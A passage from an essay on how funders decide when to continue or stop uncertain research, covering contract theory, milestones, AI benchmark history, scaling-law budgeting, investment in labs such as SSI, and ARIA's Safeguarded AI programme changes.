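A researcher may also work hard on something too safe. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who has two periods and can use either a known method or a new one. The funder sees whether each attempt succeeds, but not which method the researcher used.

Suppose a researcher has two attempts and a known method that succeeds half the time. There is a 40% chance that a new method always works and a 60% chance that it never does. Trying the new method first, and returning to the known one after a failure, gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 successes on average, compared with 1.0 from using the known method twice. But the new method is more likely to fail on the first attempt, so a bonus for early success would push the researcher towards the known method.

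Manso's best contract for encouraging the new method pays nothing for a success in the first period and rewards success in the second. It may even pay for an early failure, if that is better evidence of trying the new method than two successes are. Suppose the known method succeeds 80% of the time and the new one has a 70% chance of always working. An early failure is then 1.5 times as likely with the new method (30% against 20%), while two successes are only 1.1 times as likely (70% against 64%).

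This result depends on the researcher having a safe alternative that the funder cannot rule out. The funder also has to commit to a long-term contract, because exploration costs more to encourage under short-term contracts and sometimes cannot be encouraged at all. Manso's contract protects the researcher after a failure, but the researcher then drops the failed method and returns to the known one, so the contract is compatible with a strict rule for abandoning approaches.

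Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory. They paid some participants a fixed wage, some a share of all their profits, and some a share of only their profits from the second half of the experiment. Those paid only for later profits explored more and were more likely to discover something new. This is evidence that such a contract changes people's choices, but a short task cannot show how well it works over years of research.

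### When a milestone helps

A funder can set a milestone that everyone can see, such as a working prototype, instead of relying on reports. Reaching it is evidence that a project is workable only if workable projects are more likely to reach it than unworkable ones. When a project reaches the milestone, the odds that it is workable are multiplied by the probability that a workable project would reach it, divided by the probability that an unworkable one would.

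*Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) studies a milestone that unworkable projects can also reach, but at a lower rate. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of being workable at the start, and the rates are 0.4 a year for workable projects and 0.2 for unworkable ones. A project that reaches the milestone immediately then has a 67% chance of being workable. This chance is lower the later the milestone is reached, and it is back to 50% at 3.5 years. A project that reaches the milestone after that looks less promising than it did at the start. In Wolf's model, the funder gives researchers who reach the milestone early more time for the next stage, and may replace those who reach it late.

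A misleading milestone can be worse than no milestone. Suppose a funder has 100 projects, half of them workable. Each project costs 1 to finish, and a workable one then brings in 3. The funder can continue every project or only those that pass a milestone.

| Who passes the milestone | Workable projects continued | Unworkable projects continued | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No milestone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
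| 80% of workable, 20% of unworkable | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 50% of each | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 40% of workable, 60% of unworkable | 20 | 30 | 10 |

A funder who relies on the misleading milestone in the last row gains less than one who tosses a coin for each project. This can happen when the best approach starts slowly, much as the correct route through the harder maze first led robots away from the goal. The loss comes from trusting the milestone, which a funder who knew the pass rates would ignore.

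Paying researchers to pass a good milestone can also make it less useful, because they may prepare for it at the expense of the project. Suppose the funder adds a bonus for passing the milestone in the second row. If 90% of workable projects and 80% of unworkable ones now pass, and a quarter of the workable ones that pass no longer succeed, the net gain falls from 70 to about 16.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker with several tasks. When the worker's costs depend only on total effort, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others, and the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance. The threat of losing funding can also distort effort, even without a bonus. In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, Cornelli and Yosha (2003) showed that an entrepreneur whose investor can abandon the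 project has a reason to make short-term results look better than they are.

### Doubts about applying the models to AI research

The stopping rule requires the funder to know *r*, the rate at which a workable approach would succeed. For an AI capability that nobody has built, *r* is usually a guess. If a workable approach is equally likely to have a rate of 0.35 or 0.05, the average is still 0.2, but the best time to stop falls from 5.5 years to 3.1. A fast approach would probably have succeeded by then, so a workable approach that has not yet succeeded is probably slow. At 3.1 years there is still a 37% chance that the approach is workable, but at a rate of 0.05 even an approach certain to be workable would only just repay its cost.

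The rate may also rise as computers improve. If a lack of computing power keeps *r* at 0.02, five years without results lower the chance that the approach is workable from 50% to about 48%. A funder who assumed a rate of 0.2 would put the chance at 27% and might abandon the idea for good. But the approach isn't worth funding at a rate of 0.02, so the best plan is to pause and try again with better hardware.

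The rule also assumes that the only alternative is to give up. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) lets a funder pay a fixed cost to switch to a new approach, and gives retraining a poorly performing AI model from scratch as an example. The funder can see progress but not the researcher's effort. Hidden effort makes the funder give up sooner when a project cannot be restarted. When it can, the funder may switch too readily if a new approach starts close to completion, and too reluctantly if it starts far from completion.

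In the one-stage example, the funder should leave sooner if they can always switch to a new approach with its own 50% chance of being workable. If switching costs as much as a year of funding, the funder should leave an approach that has shown no results after 3.9 years instead of 5.5. If switching costs as much as three months of funding, the funder should leave after 2.1 years.

These shorter times assume that each approach succeeds or fails independently of the others. AI projects often share hardware, data and ideas, so several approaches may fail for the same reason. A funder who gave each new approach a 50% chance of success would then be too optimistic and could keep switching for too long.

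## How funders of AI research have used progress metrics

Funders of AI research have rarely known how quickly a workable approach would succeed, which they would need to know to apply the stopping rule. They have relied instead on a field's results so far, scores on shared tests, researchers' reputations, and sometimes other people's progress.

### Judging a field by its results

In the early 1960s, American government agencies funded research on translating Russian by computer. They set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Labs, to assess the work. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no immediate prospect of useful results. It recommended funding linguistics as a science and tools to help human translators.

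The committee did have a graded measure: readers rated how clear each translation was and how much of the meaning it kept. But ratings from one moment cannot show how fast a field is improving, and the best-known earlier result was a misleading comparison. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The committee noted that this output was more readable than that of systems ten years later. However, the demonstrators had chosen simple sentences, while the later systems translated ordinary text, so tracking readability alone would have given the false impression that the field was getting worse.

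Pierce then attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter, comparing its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), this criticism largely ended American funding for computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one further attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a broader review from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. His 1973 report found some useful work in automation and in computer models of the brain, but very little in the general-purpose robotics that was supposed to connect them. Lighthill blamed the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets more steps. If each step has ten options, a program that tries every sequence and takes one second on a five-step puzzle would need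 more than a day for a ten-step one. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards.

This argument went beyond past results by giving a reason why success on small problems would not carry over to large ones. It was a good guide to programs that searched blindly, but less useful for programs that learn which options are worth trying, few of which existed in 1973.

Both reports were largely right about the systems of their day. But they gave funders little help in telling whether a field would succeed in forty years or never, because either kind of field could have produced the same results by the time the reports were written.

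### From reputations to scores

The American military's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), protected the leading AI laboratories from most of this criticism. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing work, believed in funding people instead of projects. According to Koch and Peterson, ARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million in 1963, and for about three decades it made yearly grants of $2 million to $3 million to a small number of elite groups and attached few conditions to the money.

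Koch and Peterson cite a DARPA-commissioned history of the agency's large computing programme of the 1980s. According to this history, some managers lacked the expertise to judge the research, and the grant holders had an unspoken agreement not to embarrass one another in front of them. A manager therefore watched for nervousness and perspiration in the speaker, and for boredom or confusion in the other researchers. These signs may have shown who was confident, but a researcher can be confident about an approach that will fail.

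AI funding collapsed in the late 1980s, after *expert systems*, programs that reasoned from handwritten rules, had failed to meet expectations. By then Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, had proposed using a contest to award a small budget for speech recognition. DARPA would choose a task and a set of recordings that the competitors had not heard, and the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987.

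Counting correct words gives partial credit. A program that made a mistake in every sentence might still get 70% of the words right, and DARPA could see whether it reached 75% the next year. The ALPAC committee had mainly asked whether machine translation was good enough to replace a human translator, and a field can improve for decades without meeting that standard.

The two entrants in the first contest were Carnegie Mellon University, whose program used rules written by experts, and the engineering company BBN, whose program used a hidden Markov model. Such models use statistics to estimate which words most probably produced the sounds, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". BBN's program won narrowly, which could have been luck, but the statistical approach won decisively the following year, when five more teams joined.

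The contest revealed promise in hidden Markov models that experts had missed. The models had existed since the 1960s, but John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's program, told Koch and Peterson that earlier computers and datasets had been too small for them. A similar contest in 1970 might well have favoured the hand-written rules and given DARPA a clear but misleading answer.

### What the tests bought and what they narrowed

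Shared tests, or *benchmarks*, soon spread from speech to other parts of AI. Researchers could now compare programs without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence. Newcomers could get attention by scoring well, and funders without technical training could follow a table of results. Koch and Peterson argue that AI's most dramatic progress came after the field let outsiders set its goals, and largely for that reason.

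They also describe a drawback, based on 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. From 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose steeply, while work on competing methods stayed roughly flat and so became a much smaller part of the field. A record score had become almost essential for publication at the main conferences, and the safest way to get one was to make a small change to the current best method.

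Funding projects by their benchmark rank can exclude a better approach. Suppose the leading method gains one point a year on a benchmark, and a new method starts five points behind but gains two points a year. The new method would draw level after five years. A researcher with a three-year grant would finish two points behind, with no record score to publish, and a funder who looked only at the ranking would end the project.

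But the publication counts cannot show that the neglected methods deserved more support, since researchers may have left them because they worked less well. Benchmarks also cannot be the whole explanation, because in the 1990s and 2000s they coexisted with many competing methods, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Koch and Peterson attribute that variety partly to reviewers who still valued theory and efficiency, and partly to small datasets and slow computers, which kept these methods roughly competitive. Later, companies with vast data and computing power had their own reasons to prefer larger neural networks.

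### Could a metric have shown the promise of neural networks?

Neural networks were out of favour for long periods. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind could not solve certain basic problems, such as detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Interest revived in the 1980s, when researchers trained networks with intermediate layers that could solve such problems, but declined again in the late 1990s.

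The benchmark scores of the time gave funders no strong reason to disagree. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues compared methods for reading handwritten digits and found that good neural networks and good support vector machines both misread roughly 1% of the images. Neural networks were also slow and unreliable to train, so a funder could reasonably have preferred support vector machines, which were about as accurate and had a better theory.

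In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Koch and Peterson describe it as nearly identical in design to LeNet, LeCun's 1989 network. The main change was size, which grew from about 10,000 parameters to 60 million because AlexNet's designers could train it on graphics cards.

The useful measurement would have been how quickly accuracy improved with more data and computing power. Early machine-learning papers often included such a measurement, called a *learning curve*, before tables of final scores replaced it. In this invented example, the steeper curve belongs to the method that loses at first:

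| Training examples | Errors with method A | Errors with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 12% | 10% |

Method A has fewer errors in each of the first three rows. But method B's errors fall by about three eighths with each tenfold increase in data, while method A's are levelling off, so a funder with only those three rows could predict that method B would soon take the lead.

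It is much less clear that anyone could have drawn such a curve for neural networks early enough. The image collection used in the 2012 contest had 1.3 million labelled pictures, far more than earlier academic collections. In the 1970s there was neither enough data nor a widely known way to train networks with several layers. In the 1990s a funder could have paid for learning curves on small problems, but badly trained networks would have made the approach look worse than it was. Other methods with steep early curves might also have misled funders by levelling off before becoming useful.

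Some funders supported neural networks without waiting for a winning score. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a group led by Geoffrey Hinton in 2004, eight years before his students built AlexNet. The group's members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The institute judged the people and ideas well, but we cannot infer from one remembered success how often similar judgements fail.

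### Grants that tolerate early failure

A comparison of many scientists gives better evidence than one famous success. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chose scientists and supported them for five years at a time. Its first review was fairly lenient, and scientists who lost support received temporary funding to wind down their work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funded specific projects for three to five years, reviewed them closely and was less forgiving of failure.

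The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They chose prizewinners because HHMI picked people who were already outstanding, so comparing its scientists with ordinary NIH scientists would have been unfair. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's work changed.

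HHMI support was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. By one measure, the HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that attracted less attention than any of their earlier ones, after adjusting for age. We would expect both more major successes and more failures if the grants encouraged people to take risks.

The 96% increase in top papers overstates the gain in quality, because part of it comes from publishing more papers. If a comparable scientist would have published 100 papers, two of them in the top 1%, the same scientist with HHMI support would publish 139, about four of them in the top 1%. The share of top papers would rise from 2% to 2.8%.

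HHMI did not assign its grants at random, so its panel may have recognised scientists who were about to do especially good work from signs that their publication records did not show. HHMI's prestige and generous funding could also have attracted citations and talented students. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of tolerating failure. It also covers elite biologists, who could keep publishing while a risky idea matured, so it provides little evidence about an unproven AI project that may produce nothing for ten years.

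### The case against objectives

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman generalise from their experiments with novelty search, which solved mazes by ignoring the goal. They argue that the steps leading to an ambitious discovery usually do not resemble it. The people who developed vacuum tubes, for example, were not trying to build computers. A funder who asks every applicant for an objective and a plan to reach it will favour projects that already look close to the goal, which may be dead ends.

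Stanley and Lehman also object to funding only what reviewers agree on. Suppose five reviewers give one proposal 4 points each, and give another 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. The averages are 4 and 3.4, so most panels would choose the first. Stanley and Lehman suggest that funders should sometimes choose proposals that divide experts, because agreement tends to favour familiar ideas.

Their argument is strongest for distant goals when many small explorations are possible. Novelty search could test huge numbers of simulated robots using little compute, but a research agency can fund far fewer projects. Novelty search also lost most of its advantage when the robots' maze had no outer walls, and research has few comparable boundaries.

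The main argument for metrics is that a funder without them has trouble detecting failure. Koch and Peterson describe AI before benchmarks, when researchers had unusual freedom to set their own agendas. The field split into rival schools, each with its own idea of intelligence, and no result could settle their disputes. Researchers competed for attention by demonstrating programs on small puzzles and predicting larger successes. The critic Hubert Dreyfus, repeating his brother's comparison, often likened this to the first primate to climb a tree claiming a first step towards the moon.

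A funder can limit its losses by giving every project a small fixed sum. If 20 projects cost $1 million each and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, and the funder can lose no more than $1 million on any of them. But if none has succeeded yet and the next stage costs $10 million, the funder still has to choose which project to continue.

### Buying larger training runs one step at a time

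For large language models, companies found a measurement that helps with that choice. A 2020 OpenAI study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute reduced a model's loss by the same proportion, if the model and its data grew to match. Their exponent of about 0.05 means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89.

A company can use this to split one large gamble into several smaller ones. The table is based on the assumptions that the first run has a loss of 3.00 and that cost is proportional to compute.

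| Cost of the run | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.00 |
| $10 million | 2.67 |
| $100 million | 2.38 |
| $1 billion | 2.12 |

If the $10 million run gives a loss of 2.67, the company has some reason to pay for the next run. If it gives 2.90, the company can stop and look for the fault. The three smaller runs together cost $111 million, so the company can check the trend three times for about 11% of the cost of the largest run.

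A scaling curve predicts a model's loss more reliably than its abilities and doesn't predict revenue, but it gives managers a definite forecast to show investors. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is "really unpredictable". Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, while the American government spent just over $6 billion on AI research.

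François Chollet, who developed widely used deep-learning software at Google, was sceptical about these returns. He told Koch and Peterson that the cost of a training run had risen from $1 million to $100 million while the models had become perhaps twice as good, and guessed that runs costing billions might add another 20%. Models have improved far more than that since, though much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and better methods. The loss curve had justified the spending, but it did not show where the largest gains would come from.

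Progress metrics also affect which research gets funding. When a metric has improved smoothly with spending, researchers can request ten times their last budget and cite the result the curve predicts. This puts approaches that need a new idea at a disadvantage, even if they are more promising, because their researchers have no comparable prediction to cite.

### Investing without public results

Some investors have nevertheless paid large sums for approaches with no public progress curve. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence without releasing other products first. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) gives its early funding history. The companies did not disclose the size of the latest investment, from Nvidia, but eWeek's *Nvidia Invests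 Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI* cites Bloomberg for the reported $5 billion.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | about $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | reportedly $5 billion, from Nvidia | not disclosed |

Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI had no product or revenue when Nvidia invested.

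Investors can justify such a valuation without much confidence that SSI will succeed. If success would make SSI worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worthless, $32 billion is a fair price at a 3.2% chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting and dilution from later funding rounds. On the same assumptions, $5 billion implies a 0.5% chance. The rise between the two rounds might mean that investors saw progress in SSI's research, but it might equally mean that they expected AI in general to make more money, so outsiders cannot use the valuation to measure progress.

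*Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 机器之心, reports that Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and argued in late 2025 that AI was returning to research. He expected larger models to keep improving but thought more scale alone was unlikely to repeat the fundamental leaps of the previous decade. If he is right, the scaling trend is a poor guide to where the next large advance will come from.

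Nvidia may have had better evidence than the public. It announced that it had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. SSI announced that this research had reached the point where it was worth scaling, and that the money would let it use ten times as much compute within a year. Shah and Ofer also argued about a tenfold increase, but in SSI's case outsiders have no result from the smaller search. SSI did not publish a test that its research had passed, so nobody else can check whether the milestone was demanding.

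Nvidia also had a commercial motive. It sells AI chips, and SSI had until then relied mainly on chips made by Google. The investment was valuable to Nvidia partly because it brought in a large new user of its hardware, regardless of how the research turned out.

Investors' public statements are even harder to interpret. In August 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that a new model he had tried would be the year's most important release. He did not name the developer, but 机器之心 connected his statement with rumours about SSI's first model. Casado's firm owned part of SSI, so he would profit from its success. If he meant SSI's model, his praise is weak evidence, even if it was sincere.

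Other new laboratories have raised money for reinforcement learning. In September 2025, Periodic Labs announced $300 million in funding for a plan to have automated laboratories run experiments proposed by AI and to use the results as rewards. Reflection AI, whose founders had worked on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, announced $2 billion the following month. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience instead of human text. Press reports in early 2026 put its first round at about $1 billion.

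These companies cannot rely on pretraining loss to show investors that their central idea works, and investors could not judge from a flat reward whether success was near. The founders' records provide some of the missing evidence. NVIDIA, for instance, cited a "world-class team" when it invested in Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. A strong record raises the chance that a team has chosen a workable approach, but it does not change as the project goes on, so investors cannot use it to decide when to stop funding it.

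### How a philanthropic funder used forecasts

Funders concerned with AI safety need to know when dangerous capabilities might arrive and whether their own projects are working. The largest of them is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and treated this as enough to make AI risk one of the funder's major priorities.

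Twenty years from 2016 is 2036, the year Davidson later used in his forecast from past failures. Davidson and Cotra wrote their timeline reports while working for Open Philanthropy. The reports came out in 2020 and 2021, several years after Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority, so Davidson and Cotra were examining a decision it had already made. The reports may have affected how much it spent afterwards, but they contain no rule for turning a probability into a budget. If spending were proportional to the chance of AGI by 2036, Davidson's range of 1% to 18% would support budgets that differed by a factor of 18.

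Open Philanthropy also paid others to make better measurements. In November 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks that would test AI agents on difficult tasks with real consequences. It wanted results that would help people with very different expectations agree about what AI could soon do. It has also been a major funder of Epoch AI, which produces the capabilities index. Funding a benchmark is easier to justify than using one to choose projects, because the benchmark can be useful whichever forecast turns out to be right.

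Theoretical safety research was harder to judge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, worked on mathematical questions about how an ideal agent should reason. It had no benchmark, and its papers were far from mainstream machine learning. Open Philanthropy asked several technical advisers and outside academics to review some of these papers. In its public explanation of the resulting grant, it expressed strong reservations about the research and described the progress as limited.

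| Year | Grant to MIRI | Evidence about its research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Mostly unenthusiastic reviews |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive review of a new result on reasoning under logical uncertainty |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | Much of the newer research was private |

In 2017, Open Philanthropy raised its yearly grant from $500,000 to $1.25 million, citing a favourable review by a respected machine-learning researcher as an important reason. An expert can recognise progress that no score would show, but one reviewer is a small sample, and this one disagreed with most earlier reviewers.

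In December 2020, some months after the largest grant, MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The researchers disclosed this themselves when they had been free to continue, which shows how long such a failure can go unseen by outsiders. The grants may still have been reasonable, since a funder that supports unlikely ideas should expect most of them to fail.

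### How ARIA responded to faster progress

A project can also lose its value because someone else is likely to solve the problem first. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) faced this in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. Its original plan included a single £18 million grant for machine-learning research, which ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered to a new organisation.

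ARIA first divided this spending into stages. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, up to five teams received money to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and one non-profit organisation would then win the £18 million. ARIA cancelled the second stage in November 2025, close to its deadline.

David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same pattern over the last four or five models. He now expected ordinary commercial development to produce many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to pay for. He had already thought that probably no team would win the grant. A colleague suggested stopping, and the agency's chief executive agreed.

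Progress elsewhere can change the decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that the research would be worth £100 million and the winning team has a 50% chance of success. The expected benefit is £50 million, above the £18 million cost. If there is a 70% chance that companies will produce the same thing anyway, and the two chances are independent, the benefit that depends on the grant falls to £15 million. ARIA should then stop, even though the team's own chance of success is unchanged. With these numbers, the grant is no longer worthwhile if the chance that companies will do the work exceeds 64%.

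The METR trend was useful evidence for this decision, but it mainly tracked how well AI agents completed software tasks. ARIA's research required models to describe physical systems mathematically and prove that a controller was safe. Dalrymple had to judge that progress on software tasks would soon bring progress on this work too.

Other parts of the programme changed too:

| Part of the programme | Decision |
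|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | Cancelled, with its £18 million moved to tools |
| Tools for writing and checking proofs | Expanded to cover more kinds of system |
| Trials in areas such as energy and supply chains | Existing projects continued, but ARIA dropped the planned second round |
| Cybersecurity | Became the main area of application |

Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives a second reason for the changes. The programme had hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only inside a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". That agreement had become less likely to come in time, so Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, redirected the programme towards making society more resilient. This reason was a political judgement that could not have come from a benchmark.

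ARIA's trials in energy and supply chains were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general chatbot, on the hypothesis that companies might not make the riskiest systems openly available. On its programme page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA concluded that events had falsified this hypothesis. Few funders state so plainly which belief a project depended on. Stating the belief helps a funder decide when to stop, because the funder can watch for evidence against it even if the project has no measure of progress.

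All the explanations come from ARIA, which wrote them after making its decisions. They are consistent with where the money went, but they cannot show how much each reason mattered. For example, the quality of the proposals may have contributed to Dalrymple's doubt that any team would win.

ARIA's newer cybersecurity grants have much shorter stages. Teams work in eight-week cycles, building software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and a separate group tries to break each finished system. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them. The short cycles suit work in which a team can prove one property at a time and a computer can check each proof. A project with a long hidden first stage, such as the research on neural networks before 2012, would probably have no results after eight weeks.
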